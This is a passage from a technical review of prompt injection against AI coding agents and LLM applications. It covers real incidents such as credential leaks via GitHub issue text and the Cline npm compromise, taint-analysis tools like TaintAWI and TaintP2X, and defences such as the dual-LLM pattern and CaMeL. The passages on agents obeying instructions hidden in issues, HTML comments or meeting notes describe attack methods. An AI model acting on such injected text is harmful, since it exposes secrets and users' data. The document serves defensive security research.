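The security company Aikido drew attention to the pattern in December 2025. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* describes an attack on a private copy of the repository for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. The repository's workflow put issue text into the agent's prompt through environment variables. The agent followed an instruction in a test issue and published the workflow's credentials by editing that issue. Google fixed the workflow within four days. Daelman says at least five Fortune 500 companies have similar flaws and lists risky settings for Anthropic's, OpenAI's and GitHub's actions, but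 demonstrates only the Gemini attack in detail. According to CyberScoop's *More evidence your AI agents can be turned against you*, Aikido was withholding some of its evidence while it worked with affected companies.

The next case, which ended in a real compromise, involved Cline, a coding tool with about five million installs. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow that pasted each issue's title into a prompt for Claude, gave the agent a shell and let anyone with a GitHub account trigger it. In *Clinejection*, adnanthekhan showed that an outsider could use this workflow, and a cache it shared with the project's other workflows, to get the credentials for publishing Cline. The researcher reported this on 1 January 2026, got no substantive answer, and went public on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow that day but revoked the wrong credential for npm, the main registry of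 JavaScript packages.

On 17 February someone used the still-valid credential to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program that installed a second AI agent on users' machines. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate that it was downloaded 4,000 times before Cline withdrew it. The security advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), attributes the release to a compromised publishing credential. adnanthekhan considers the issue workflow the most obvious entry point but could not establish that the attacker used it.

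In June 2026, Microsoft published details of a flaw in Anthropic's Claude Code action. The action could run shell commands in a sandbox with credentials removed, but its file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox. In a test, injected text made the agent read the workflow's API key and disclose it in a disguised form. Anthropic had fixed the flaw on 5 May, six days after Microsoft reported it to the company. Microsoft had started looking for flaws after noticing injection attempts in public repositories. One attacker had hidden instructions in an HTML comment, which isn't visible in a browser but is still included in the text given to the model.

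*GitInject* (2026) reproduced eleven attacks on real GitHub infrastructure, and at least one worked against each of the four AI providers in its default configuration.

### Sources, sinks and guards

TaintAWI assumes an attacker who can open issues, submit pull requests and post comments, but cannot change workflow files, repository settings or secrets. Its taint sources are the event fields this attacker can fill in, including titles, bodies, comments, reviews, branch names and commit messages. Any expression that converts a whole event to text is also a source.

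There are two kinds of sink. A *prompt-to-agent* (P2A) sink is a prompt input of an action whose model has tools, such as `prompt` in the Codex action. A *prompt-to-script* (P2S) sink is a later operation that uses the model's answer and can change something, such as a shell step that edits an issue or pushes code. `ai-inference` normally gives its model no tools, so an instruction injected into its prompt does no damage until a script acts on the answer.

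Unlike CodeQL's default query, TaintAWI counts an action's prompt input as a sink whether the model receives it as a system message or a user message. This makes sense because the input holds both the maintainer's instructions and untrusted text.

TaintAWI looks for *guards* that restrict who can start the agent, rather than sanitizers that make text safe. The Codex and Claude actions have settings for this. A workflow can also have its own condition, for example that the sender is a collaborator or that a maintainer has first applied a particular label. A setting that admits everyone, such as `allow-users: "*"`, does not count as a guard.

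A sentence in the prompt that tells the model to ignore injection attempts doesn't count either. Wang and colleagues reason that nothing enforces this sentence, because the model reads it as part of the same text as the attack. *Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attack on Google's action for Gemini CLI that obtained credentials, even though the action came with a prompt that labelled user input as untrusted and a list of permitted commands. Microsoft recommends such warnings in prompts, but only to reduce noise and block simple attacks.

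TaintAWI accepts guards as sanitizers, treating a path as safe once it finds an effective one. But a guard checks only who started the run, not who wrote the text, so TaintAWI can miss two kinds of attack. Fendley and colleagues describe attacks in which an authorised maintainer starts the agent on a stranger's issue. The stranger may have hidden an instruction in it, or may edit it after the maintainer has looked. Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* explains that when a guard admits trusted bots, an outsider can sometimes get one to trigger the workflow.

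### Five rules and two alerts

To trace the flows, TaintAWI turns each workflow into a graph

G = (V, E_cf, E_df, α).

The nodes in V are the workflow's values and the places where something runs. An edge in E_cf means one thing may run after another, and an edge in E_df means one value may flow into another. α holds details about each node, such as its job and the action it calls.

TaintAWI builds the graph in three stages. It first connects what it can within one file, including simple assignments inside shell scripts. Next it links outputs to their uses across steps, jobs and reusable workflows. Finally it looks up each action in a table of specifications and marks the action's prompt inputs, model-written outputs and guard settings. These specifications work like CodeQL's library models.

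It then applies five rules. In the table, τ(v) = ⊤ means node v is tainted, u ⇝ v means a data-flow path leads from u to v, and A is one call to an action.

| Rule | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Source | u ∈ Src ⇒ τ(u) = ⊤ | A value that an outsider can write is tainted. |
| 2. Propagation | τ(u) = ⊤, u ⇝ v ⇒ τ(v) = ⊤ | Taint follows data flow. |
| 3. Prompt-to-agent | τ(u) = ⊤, u ∈ Prompt(A), A ∈ Agentic ⇒ P2A | Taint in the prompt of a model with tools is a finding. |
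| 4. Model output | τ(u) = ⊤, u ∈ Prompt(A), v ∈ Output(A) ⇒ τ(v) = ⊤ | If the prompt is tainted, so is everything the model returns. |
| 5. Prompt-to-script | τ(v) = ⊤, v ∈ Output(A), v ⇝ w, w ∈ Snk_P2S ⇒ P2S | Tainted model output in a sensitive operation is a finding. |

In the Codex workflow, any GitHub user can trigger the `issues` event, so Rule 1 marks the issue's title and body as tainted. Rule 2 carries the taint through the two expressions into `prompt`. The specification for the Codex action lists `prompt` as a prompt input and the action as agentic, so Rule 3 raises the P2A alert.

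Rule 4 then taints `final-message`, the agent's answer. Rule 2 again propagates the taint, first to the first job's output `labels`, then to the variable `LABELS` in the second job, and through the shell loop into `gh issue edit`. That command is a P2S sink, so Rule 5 raises the second alert. The issue number goes to the same command but is harmless, because GitHub assigns it.

Before reporting a finding, TaintAWI checks whether an attacker can reach it. Here anyone can trigger the event and `allow-users` admits everyone, so TaintAWI reports both findings.

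Rule 4 deliberately over-approximates, and TaintP2X tries to treat model output more precisely. But the rule lets TaintAWI track taint past the model call, where CodeQL's prompt queries stop.

Daelman would have judged the Codex workflow less severely, because in Daelman's view such a workflow is vulnerable only if its maintainer has also weakened a second setting, the action's safety strategy. Wang and colleagues count the flow anyway, because an attacker can still misuse whatever the sandbox permits. OpenAI acknowledged their report. *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, November 2026) described an attack that began with an injection in this same workflow, escaped the sandbox, and then used a poisoned cache to move towards the npm package for Codex. TaintAWI would have reported only the injection, since sandbox escapes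 and cache poisoning are outside its scope.

### Which actions control who can trigger them

For the table of specifications, Wang and colleagues surveyed 1,033 actions, mostly from the AI category of GitHub's marketplace. A language model read each action's documentation and metadata, and sometimes its source code, and filled in a fixed form. Two researchers checked a random sample of 100 forms and agreed with 95.9 per cent of the entries. They also checked every widely used action by hand.

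Of the 1,033 actions, 160 ran an agent with tools, 572 called a model without giving it tools, and 301 turned out not to use a language model. In total, 453 had a prompt input, 371 returned model-written text, and only 21 had a setting to control who could trigger them.

The team then ran TaintAWI on 13,392 workflows that use these actions, from 10,792 repositories, and it reported 519. The researchers reviewed every report by hand and judged 496 exploitable and 23 false alarms, a precision of 95.6 per cent. Of the 496, 343 were new. Other people had already reported the remaining 153, which were still unfixed.

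The researchers prioritized 187 of the new cases for disclosure, all in repositories that had at least one GitHub star or a record of successful runs. For 102 of these, there was no private way to report a flaw, so the researchers first asked the maintainers to set one up. By publication, maintainers had responded to 26 reports and accepted or fixed 24.

In 429 of the 496 cases, the attacker could use the title or body of an issue. P2S flows appeared in 419 cases and P2A flows in 103, including 26 workflows with both. In 307 cases the attacker could influence a shell command or a tool, but the 496 cases also include workflows where the worst outcome is a misleading comment or a wrong label.

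Maintainers had copied many of the flaws from official examples. GitHub's template for summarising new issues placed the model's reply inside quotation marks in a shell command. A quotation mark in the reply could end the quoted text early, and the shell would run whatever followed. GitHub corrected the template in late February 2026 by passing the reply through an environment variable. With the corrected template, an issue containing injected instructions can still determine what the summary says, but it can no longer add a command. Of the 519 reported workflows, 93 still used the old version.

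The results differ greatly between the main actions. The table combines the survey's count of workflows with the confirmed flaws, and the default settings come from Daelman.

| Action | Who can trigger it by default | Workflows | Confirmed flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | users with write access | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |
| Codex | users with write access | 492 | 14 | 2.8% |
| Gemini CLI | anyone the workflow admits | 244 | 31 | 12.7% |
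| `ai-inference` | anyone the workflow admits | 795 | 393 | 49.4% |

A safe default probably explains much of this gap. Of the 881 workflows in which TaintAWI found a tainted path, 335 had an effective guard in the action's settings, but only 56 had one that the maintainer had added to the workflow. Wang and colleagues conclude that action developers should restrict access by default. After the team raised the subject with Google, the company added guidance on access controls for its Gemini action.

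But the table overstates the effect of defaults. A workflow that uses `ai-inference` usually has to paste the issue into the prompt, because the model has no other way to read it. The Claude Code action can fetch the issue on its own, and TaintAWI does not detect that.

### Comparison with other scanners

Wang and colleagues ran four other tools on the same workflows. Two were pattern matchers written to detect prompt injection, one of them a set of rules from Aikido. The other two, ARGUS and CodeQL's queries for workflow files, track taint. The team gave these two TaintAWI's list of agent prompt inputs to use as sinks.

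| Tool | Workflows flagged | Of the 496 confirmed cases, found |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection Scanner | 2,079 | 78 |
| Aikido's rules | 1,658 | 73 |
| ARGUS | 831 | 66 |
| CodeQL, with added sinks | 1,486 | 76 |
| TaintAWI | 519 | 496 |

The last column is biased against the other tools. All 496 cases came from TaintAWI's own reports, so TaintAWI could not miss any of them. The other tools also had no equivalent of Rules 4 and 5, so they found none of the P2S flows. They could have found the P2A flows, and the best of them identified 78 of the 103 workflows that had one. TaintAWI's advantage in false alarms is more convincing, since it flagged about a third as many workflows as CodeQL and still found more of the P2A cases.

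The researchers disabled parts of TaintAWI to see where its advantage comes from. Without Rule 4 it found 103 of the 496 cases, and without the links between steps and jobs it found 89. Turning off script analysis lost only 54 cases. Turning off the guard check lost none but raised the number of reports from 519 to 881.

To estimate what TaintAWI misses, the team sampled 100 alerts from each of the four other tools, choosing only alerts that TaintAWI had not raised, and found 13 real flaws among the 400. TaintAWI missed them because of missing specifications, unlisted sinks and shell code it could not follow. The four tools flagged 6,054 workflows, with many duplicates, so a miss rate of about 3 per cent could mean dozens of missed flaws, perhaps more than a hundred. The sample also cannot include any flaw that all five tools missed. TaintAWI's recall is therefore unknown, and probably well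 below its precision.

### Why there are so few false alarms

TaintAWI's precision of 95.6 per cent is unusually high for static analysis, and much of it comes from the format of the files it reads. A workflow file has a fixed set of fields, and an expression names the exact value it inserts. The analyser therefore seldom has to work out which function a call refers to or what an object contains at a given moment, tasks that often cause errors in taint tracking for ordinary programs. Almost half of the confirmed paths had five nodes or fewer.

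Untrusted sources are also unusually easy to identify in GitHub workflows. In a web application, CodeQL can't distinguish a customer's form entry from a clerk's. GitHub, however, documents what every event field contains, and its permission system separates people with write access from everyone else. TaintAWI can therefore often determine from the workflow file whether an outsider can both supply the text and start the agent. This accounts for much of its precision. With the guard check off, the 496 confirmed cases would be 56 per cent of 881 reports.

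Even if all 93 copies of GitHub's old template were among the confirmed cases, leaving them out would lower the precision only to 94.6 per cent.

Wang and colleagues reviewed their own tool's reports against their own threat model, and a report could count as a true alarm without any model having followed an injected instruction. That standard is reasonable for finding flaws before an attacker does, but it means the 95.6 per cent doesn't measure how likely an attack is to succeed. The only outside check is the 26 responses from maintainers. None disputed the flaw, but maintainers who disagree with a report may be less likely to answer it.

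### Text that the agent fetches for itself

TaintAWI propagates taint only along data-flow edges, so, like CodeQL, it misses implicit flows such as Path 5. It also misses flows through scripts in separate files, commands that a script builds at run time, and new actions not yet in its table.

A larger gap is that TaintAWI tracks event fields that the workflow file passes to the action but doesn't analyse what the action or its agent reads afterwards. Microsoft notes that the Claude Code action itself fetches the issue or pull request and builds the prompt. A stranger's text can therefore reach the model even if the workflow file contains only the maintainer's words. Daelman found that when the Claude action is set to accept any user, an attacker can almost always obtain a privileged credential, even if the agent collects the attacker's text with its own tools.

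One repair that Wang and colleagues recommend is to pass only the issue number and let the agent read the issue with a restricted command. This is an improvement, because the text then arrives as a tool result, which vendors train their models to give no authority. But TaintAWI does not treat an issue number as a source, so its P2A alert disappears even though the stranger's text still reaches the model. If Cline's maintainers had made this change, TaintAWI would have found nothing in the prompt, but the agent would still have read the malicious title when it opened the issue.

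Microsoft's main recommendation is that, however the text arrives, a workflow should never combine untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate with the outside. It also cites GitHub's own Agentic Workflows as a model of stricter isolation. A month later, Levi reported in *GitLost* that an outsider could get an agent in that system to reveal data from an organisation's private repositories by posting an issue in a public one.

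JAW, a tool by Fendley and colleagues, runs the workflow, so it can also trace text that the agent's own code fetches. It copies the repository into a private test project with fake secrets, puts unique markers in the fields an outsider controls, and records where they appear in the final request to the model. It then generates attacks and checks whether one succeeds. JAW found 4,174 workflows it could hijack among 112,568 from active repositories. This total is not directly comparable with TaintAWI's, because the collections of workflows and the definitions of success differ. TaintAWI analysed all 13,392 of its workflows in 12 minutes, whereas JAW's tracing stage alone takes about eight minutes and costs about 62 cents for each workflow that reaches it, and the search for a working attack can take an hour or more.

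## TaintP2X and the placeholder study: static analysis across the model call

TaintAWI treats everything a model returns as tainted if its prompt was tainted. This crude rule is workable for workflow files because their paths are short, but it is less practical for an ordinary Python program, which may use a model's replies in dozens of places. The function below turns a visitor's question into a database query.

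```python
def answer(question, system_msg):
    prompt = system_msg + "\nWrite an SQL query for: " + question
    sql = call_model(prompt)
    return db.execute(sql)
```

Nobody can write an exact library model for `call_model`, because it has no code to read. If a static analyser stops the taint there, it misses that a visitor can ask for a query that deletes a table. If it passes all taint through, it also reports inputs that had no effect on the reply.

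Santra, Kirat and colleagues (2026) tried the second option in *ACaM*. They planted hidden credential leaks in 14 agents and ran Pysa, an open-source taint tracker for Python, with and without a stub that copies taint from a model call's input to its output. They scored the results on seven facts about each leak, such as where the secret came from and which functions it passed through. Pysa scored 0.342 out of 1 without the stub and 0.225 with it, because the stub added noise that the analysis could not resolve.

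### How TaintP2X follows a model's output

*TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) also runs on Pysa, but it starts from the model's output, which it treats as a taint source, and then checks whether an outsider could have influenced the prompt. It looks for *prompt-to-anything injection*, where an attacker influences a prompt and the program then executes or otherwise acts on the reply without adequate checks.

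TaintP2X first finds the model calls using a list of 97 functions that return model output, 49 from providers' own interfaces and 48 from libraries such as LangChain that wrap them. Developers often add their own wrappers, like `call_model` above, so TaintP2X extracts the code around each listed call and asks a language model, DeepSeek-V3, whether the enclosing function also returns model output. If it does, TaintP2X treats that function as a source too.

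Next, Pysa traces the output towards 236 sink functions, which run code or commands, query databases, open files or make network requests. Working forward from the model's output and backward from the sinks, it treats a function that returns a model's reply as a source for its callers, and a function that passes its argument to a sink as a sink for its callers. Where the sets of sources and sinks overlap, TaintP2X checks for a complete path.

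DeepSeek-V3 then reviews each path. It drops the path if the prompt contains only fixed text, and it judges whether any function along the path makes the data safe. In `answer`, the reply reaches `db.execute`, the prompt includes the parameter `question`, and nothing checks the query, so TaintP2X should report this path.

The review of sanitizers matters because many of them don't work. AnyNode, a component for the image-generation program ComfyUI, uses a model to generate Python code and runs it after checking it against a blacklist of dangerous functions. A tracker that treated this check as an effective sanitizer would drop the alert. TaintP2X reported the path, and He and colleagues then got the model to write code that created a file using a function missing from the blacklist.

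The review of prompts is cruder because it produces one result per prompt and counts any function parameter as user-controlled, even if the developer's own code always supplies the value.

### Known flaws and new ones

He et al. collected 35 published vulnerabilities of this kind. TaintP2X found 27 of them, LLMSmith 17 and AgentFuzz 7. LLMSmith combines light static analysis with testing, while AgentFuzz runs an agent and searches for prompts that trigger a flaw. Neither of these two tools could analyse all 35 cases, and TaintP2X's lead is smaller on the cases they could analyse.

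| Other tool | Cases it could analyse | It found | TaintP2X found |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMSmith | 22 | 17 | 18 |
| AgentFuzz | 12 | 7 | 10 |

Each of the other tools also found two flaws that TaintP2X missed. TaintP2X's main advantage is its range, since it covers more kinds of sink and doesn't need each application to be running.

The researchers then scanned 4,772 GitHub repositories that use a model, contain a sink and have at least 50 stars. TaintP2X reported 101 paths in 75 repositories. Of these paths, 74 ended in code or command execution, 15 in reading or writing files, 9 in network requests, 2 in emails and 1 in a database query. The team submitted 40 issues to developers and left out the others mainly because they were already public, had little impact or were in test and demonstration code. Developers confirmed 7 of the 40 and fixed 5. That is a low confirmation rate, although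 a maintainer's silence doesn't mean that a report was wrong.

Further counts from the same repositories show how much each stage contributes:

| Stages in use | Reports | True | False | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taint tracking from listed calls | 218 | 79 | 139 | 36% |
| + developers' own wrappers | 263 | 95 | 168 | 36% |
| + review of sanitizers | 132 | 85 | 47 | 64% |
| + review of prompts | 114 | 78 | 36 | 68% |

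It is unclear whether these are paths or repositories, and the final 78 matches neither the 101 nor the 75, so the table is more useful for comparing stages than for estimating an error rate. The two reviews remove 132 false reports but also 17 true ones, although He and colleagues count only 4 misses. The review of prompts, which is supposed to establish whether an outsider can influence the model, does poorly, removing 7 true reports along with 11 false ones.

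He and colleagues traced the remaining false alarms to three causes. Some functions only looked like model calls. Some sinks were harmless as the program used them, for example when it started a process without a shell. And some programs had run-time checks that the analysis didn't account for.

### What the model does with each placeholder

A March 2026 study, called the placeholder study here, examines the placeholders within prompts. A *placeholder* is a slot in a prompt template that the program fills at run time, like `question` and `system_msg` above. The researchers extracted templates from 4,154 Python files, obtained model outputs for them, and described what happened to each placeholder's content. This gave them 9,083 placeholder-output pairs.

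They used 24 labels, based on how much of the content survives and what form the output takes. The labels fall roughly into these groups:

| What happens to the content | Labels |
|---|---|
| It reappears, perhaps reworded | fragment copy, keyword echo, paraphrase, translation, persona rewriting, standalone question |
| It goes into a fixed format | JSON-only template, other template, template slotting |
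| It gets shorter | general summary, evidence-constrained summary |
| It determines a value or choice | yes-or-no decision, category, ranking, computed number |
| It directs new content | content expansion, code snippet, shell commands |
| It has little or no effect | ignored, missing context, missing capabilities, policy refusal, mostly common knowledge |
| None of the above | unclassifiable |

A placeholder can have several labels, and 45.5 per cent had more than one. GPT-5.2 assigned the labels after reading the filled-in prompt and the output, and had to cite an excerpt of the output as evidence for each. Two researchers labelled 200 pairs by hand and resolved their disagreements. Their labels matched GPT-5.2's with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Only one of the 9,083 pairs was unclassifiable.

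The study's example is a text-to-SQL agent much like `answer`. A question about unpaid orders gets the labels "content expansion" and "keyword echo", because the model writes a new query that repeats some of the question's words. Taint on `question` should therefore pass to `sql`. The system message leaves no visible trace in the query, so it is labelled "ignored", and the analyser stops the message's taint at the model call.

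About 15 per cent of all pairs were labelled as cases where the model did not use the content. Passing all taint is therefore wrong fairly often, but much less often than stopping all of it would be.

### Filtering alerts with the labels

To test the labels on security flaws, the researchers took 62 files that contained both a model call and a dangerous sink, and listed 353 placeholder-sink pairs. Three reviewers judged whether an attacker who fully controlled the placeholder could get content through the model to the sink. They answered yes for 110 pairs and no for 243.

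The filter has two stages. The first discards a pair if all the placeholder's labels mean that the model did not use it: "ignored", "missing context", "missing capabilities" or "policy refusal". In the second, Claude Opus 4.6 reads the source code of the remaining pairs and judges whether an attacker could use the model's output to hijack the sink. The table compares the filter with four simpler methods. Recall is the share of real flows that a method finds, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

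| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass all taint | 31.2% | 100% | 0.475 |
| Labels only | 34.6% | 98.2% | 0.512 |
| Claude reads code, prompt and output | 75.9% | 80.0% | 0.779 |
| The same, with labels added | 89.7% | 70.9% | 0.792 |
| Two-stage filter | 98.0% | 87.3% | 0.923 |

The F1 of 0.923 is impressive, but the labels may have contributed little to it. The first stage discarded 41 pairs, 39 of them harmless. Claude then read the code and removed all but two of the 204 harmless pairs that remained. The researchers did not run the second stage alone with the same short instructions. If Claude had wrongly accepted all 39 harmless pairs that the labels removed, precision would have been about 70 per cent. If it had rejected them, the labels would have added nothing. Another version of the study, with 25 labels and 8,119 pairs, reports a lower F1 of 0.817.

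The labels can also shorten a *backward slice*, the set of program lines that can influence a chosen point. The researchers used CodeQL to compute slices for the prompts in 295 files and cut the lines that fed only unused placeholders. The average slice shrank by 15 per cent in the 26 files that had such lines, but by only 1.3 per cent over all 295. In the best case, an agent called BabyCommandAGI, the slice went from 127 lines to 79.

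### Ordinary inputs and hostile ones

A label describes what one model did with one value. To discard a security alert safely, an analyser needs to know that no value of the placeholder can affect the output. Let P(o | v) be the probability that the model returns output o when the placeholder contains v and the rest of the prompt stays the same. The requirement is then

P(o | v) = P(o | v′)  for every o, v and v′.

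This is noninterference for a single model call. Running the prompt with an ordinary value can't establish this property, because an attacker looks for a value that changes the output.

The placeholder `system_msg` shows the danger of filtering by label. If its value is "You are a helpful database assistant", it leaves no trace in the query, and "ignored" is a fair description. But if an outsider can write to it, as on Path 1, it is the most powerful slot in the prompt. The filter still discards the alert, because it relies on the label and doesn't check who supplies the value. In the two real flows that the first stage wrongly discarded, GPT-5.2 had similarly labelled the placeholders "ignored" although they influenced the output indirectly. The researchers give the example of a system prompt that subtly changes the style of generated code.

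Two errors in 41 may be too many for a filter, because an attacker can look for the slots where the label is wrong. The rate also depends on the judgment of reviewers who saw the code and a sample output.

One part of the study does use hostile inputs. The researchers reproduced six prompt-injection flaws in OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework written in TypeScript, and labelled each placeholder before and after the developers' fix. Before the fixes, the model acted on all six injections, and the label was "content expansion". After the fixes, it was "ignored" in five cases and "policy refusal" in one. The labels were correct for all 12 versions, which is good evidence that they can record whether a particular attack works, but they can't show that a different attack would fail against the fixed code.

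Labels also depend on the model. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) tested five attack scenarios on seven models in an application that makes web requests. The models differed substantially in how easily an attacker could misdirect them, so a developer who changes models would have to remeasure the labels. Santra and colleagues built ten working exploits with a small model that had little safety training. Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked the blunt versions, but all ten worked once the researchers reworded them more subtly.

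It is safer to use the labels to decide which alerts to read first, because a wrong label then delays an alert instead of deleting it. In a related proposal, *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) gives an alert lower priority if its variable never depends on user, model or tool output, and higher priority if someone has observed model output reaching a shell.

### The first half of Path 3

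In the first half of Path 3, `research` saves a model's summary of a stranger's web page to memory. TaintP2X would probably recognise `call_model` as a wrapper and treat the summary as tainted. The prompt should also pass the review of prompts, because it contains a fetched page. But TaintP2X's sinks are mostly functions that execute something or reach outside the program, and `memory.save`, which stores a note for a later prompt, is not one of them. TaintP2X would raise an alert only if `memory.save` called a listed function, such as one that opens a file. A developer could add `memory.save` as a sink, and TaintP2X should then report the flow.

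For the placeholder study's filter, the slot is `page` and its most likely label is "general summary". The filter propagates taint for that label, so in the second stage Claude would have to judge whether a saved summary can cause harm. If its input shows that the next session's system message includes the summary, Claude should keep the alert.

Ranking alerts by label could still put this one near the bottom. Only 1 of the 43 summarised pairs in the security test reached its sink, compared with 20 of the 21 pairs labelled "code snippet", and the researchers suggest using such rates to score risk. Their sinks were functions that run code, query databases, make network requests or load unsafe data, and programs seldom pass summaries to those. A summary on Path 3 causes harm by becoming part of the next system message, so a low rate for those sinks is weak evidence of its risk.

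### Other static analysers for agent code

To follow the second half of Path 3, an analyser must connect the saved summary with the later read. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a tool from some of the researchers behind TaintP2X and TaintAWI, makes such connections for agents written in five common frameworks. One example is two agents that share a session object. In the source code the session is just a function argument, but the framework uses it to carry information from one agent's run to another's, a link that an ordinary data-flow graph misses. AgentFlow represents prompts, tools and memory as nodes in a graph and adds the links that the framework creates. In 5,399 programs it found 238 possible flows from prompts to risky tools. The support assistant has its own memory module, so AgentFlow would need a description of that module before it could connect the summary with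 the later read.

ACaM, Santra and colleagues' tool, comes closer to covering all of Path 3. It treats files, databases and shared variables as channels and connects each component that writes to a channel with those that read from it. It also tracks secrets and untrusted text separately. A single secrecy scale would give a public web page the lowest label, so if a program combined the page with a secret, the result would be labeled secret, with no record that part of it came from an untrusted source.

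ACaM also treats every tool the model can call as a possible recipient once untrusted text is in the model's context. This is as cautious as the stub that made Pysa worse, but ACaM, unlike Pysa, identifies which tools the model can call. It scored 0.980 on the planted leaks. In 43 real agents, it found 1,692 paths by which outside text could reach the model's context through a tool. A second model checked these paths, and the researchers turned a few of ACaM's findings into the ten working exploits. The 1,692 paths include those that carry ordinary tool results, so the count doesn't measure how often a stranger's text reaches a privileged position.

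*Agent Audit* (2026) describes a Python scanner that looks for user input joined into system prompts, as on Path 1. Its taint tracking stays within one function, so it probably misses text that one function fetches and another puts in the prompt. When it detects a sanitizer, it keeps the alert but multiplies its confidence score by 0.20, which seems sensible given how the AnyNode blacklist failed.

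None of these tools distinguishes the support clerk from the customer. Sen and Liu (2026), in *Detecting Data Leaks in Multi-User LLM Apps via Automated User-Scoped Taint Analysis*, attach a user's identity to the taint. Their example is a calendar assistant that caches the model's answers by question, so a second user who asks about the day's first event gets the first user's answer. Their prototype for Rust programs passes every input's taint to the model's output and warns wherever two users' data can be combined. That works for a cache that should keep users' data separate, but the support assistant is supposed to combine the clerk's question and the customer's email in the prompt, so the warning would appear on every request.

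Tools that run on MCP servers need different taint sources. The analyser in *VIPER-MCP* (2026) treats each tool's parameters as tainted, because a model fills them in, and then tests its alerts by running the server. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) argues that an analyser must also follow what a tool returns. On Path 4, an analysis of the courier company's server could help only if the company shared its source code.

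Even a correctly traced path to a dangerous function is often not a vulnerability. In *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, Cui (2026) counted 23,866 security-sensitive operations in 67 agent repositories and could trace 41 per cent of them back to a source of input. Of 22 behaviours Cui reproduced by running the software, 20 had guards that prevented harm, one was a confirmed vulnerability and one was still awaiting disclosure.

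## The dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL

Static analysers search existing code for places where untrusted text reaches a model that can do harm. In April 2023 the developer Simon Willison proposed building agents so that this text never reaches such a model. His design (Willison, 2023, *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*) splits the work between two models. The *privileged model* takes the user's request, plans the work and can use tools. The *quarantined model* reads emails, web pages and anything else an outsider may have written, and has no tools. Willison assumes the quarantined model could start following an attacker's instructions at any moment.

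Between the two sits a *controller*, which is ordinary software. It runs the tools, calls both models and keeps untrusted text in variables. The privileged model sees only the variables' names. If the user wants a summary of the latest email, the steps are these:

1. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller stores it as `$VAR1`.
2. The privileged model requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller replaces the name with the email's text and sends that to the quarantined model.
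3. The controller stores the summary as `$VAR2` and tells the privileged model only that it is ready.
4. The privileged model writes a reply that includes the name `$VAR2`, and the controller fills in the summary on the user's screen.

An instruction hidden in the email can make the summary false, but the model with the tools never reads it, so that model's conversation stays trusted. In `run_agent`, by contrast, one untrusted tool result taints everything after it.

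A quarantined model isn't enough by itself. Willison's central rule is that its output must never reach the privileged model. On Path 3, `research` already summarises the web page with a model that has no tools, but the next session's system message breaks this rule by including the summary.

Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model sorts an email into one of a fixed set of categories and the controller can check that the answer is on the list before passing it on. This check is an endorsement, but an attacker can still influence which category the model returns.

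Willison called the proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model undoes the protection. It also fails if someone tricks the user into pasting an attacker's text into a request.

### Sending Bob a document

Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out a flaw in the pattern while introducing their own system, CaMeL. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with their example. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting, and adds that the meeting notes contain Bob's email address and the document's name. A dual-LLM assistant would work like this:

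| Step | Carried out by | Stored as |
|---|---|---|
| Find the notes of the last meeting | a tool | `$NOTES` |
| Extract the document's name from `$NOTES` | quarantined model | `$DOC` |
| Extract Bob's address from `$NOTES` | quarantined model | `$ADDRESS` |
| Fetch the file called `$DOC` | a tool | `$FILE` |
| Send `$FILE` to `$ADDRESS` | a tool | |

The privileged model plans all five steps from the user's request alone, so someone who can edit the notes can't add a step that deletes files. But they can add a line telling any model that reads the notes to give a different address for Bob. If the quarantined model follows that instruction, `$ADDRESS` contains the attacker's address and the last step sends the document there. The attacker could also change `$DOC` to get a more valuable file.

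The assistant has followed its plan exactly. The pattern protects the *control flow* (which tools run and in what order) but leaves the *data flow* (the values passed to each call) open to attack. Willison had not noticed this and added an acknowledgement to his original post.

### How CaMeL runs a plan

CaMeL keeps the two models and adds information-flow control. The privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, a language that current models write well. For Bob's document it might look like this:

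```python
notes = find_notes("last meeting")
doc = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes, str)
address = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's address?", notes, EmailStr)
file = fetch_file(doc)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=file)
```

The type `EmailStr` accepts only a well-formed email address. That rules out a paragraph of instructions, but not the attacker's address.

CaMeL runs the program in its own interpreter, which attaches what CaMeL calls a *capability* to every value. In most security work a capability is a token that a program must hold to perform an action. Here it is metadata with two parts: the sources that a value came from and the readers who may see it. Garby and colleagues represent it as a label (S, R), with S for the sources and R for the readers. When the program computes a value from two others, the result has the sources of both, and only people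 who could read both may read it:

(S₁, R₁) ⊔ (S₂, R₂) = (S₁ ∪ S₂, R₁ ∩ R₂)

In the example, `doc` and `address` inherit the notes as a source because the quarantined model derived them from `notes`.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a *policy*, a Python function that receives the call, its arguments and their capabilities, and either allows or denies the call. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from CaMeL's banking tests, where the agent may change a password only if the new password came from a trusted source.

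The policy determines what happens to Bob's document. If it requires a trusted recipient, it blocks the attack but also the legitimate request, because Bob's real address comes from the same notes and a capability records where a value came from, not whether it is correct. The assistant would have to ask the user for approval unless the user had already listed the address as trusted. If the policy instead requires the recipient to be one of the file's readers, the assistant can send Bob a document that is already shared with him but can't send it to the attacker. An attacker could still make the assistant send Bob the wrong document, as long as Bob is allowed to read it.

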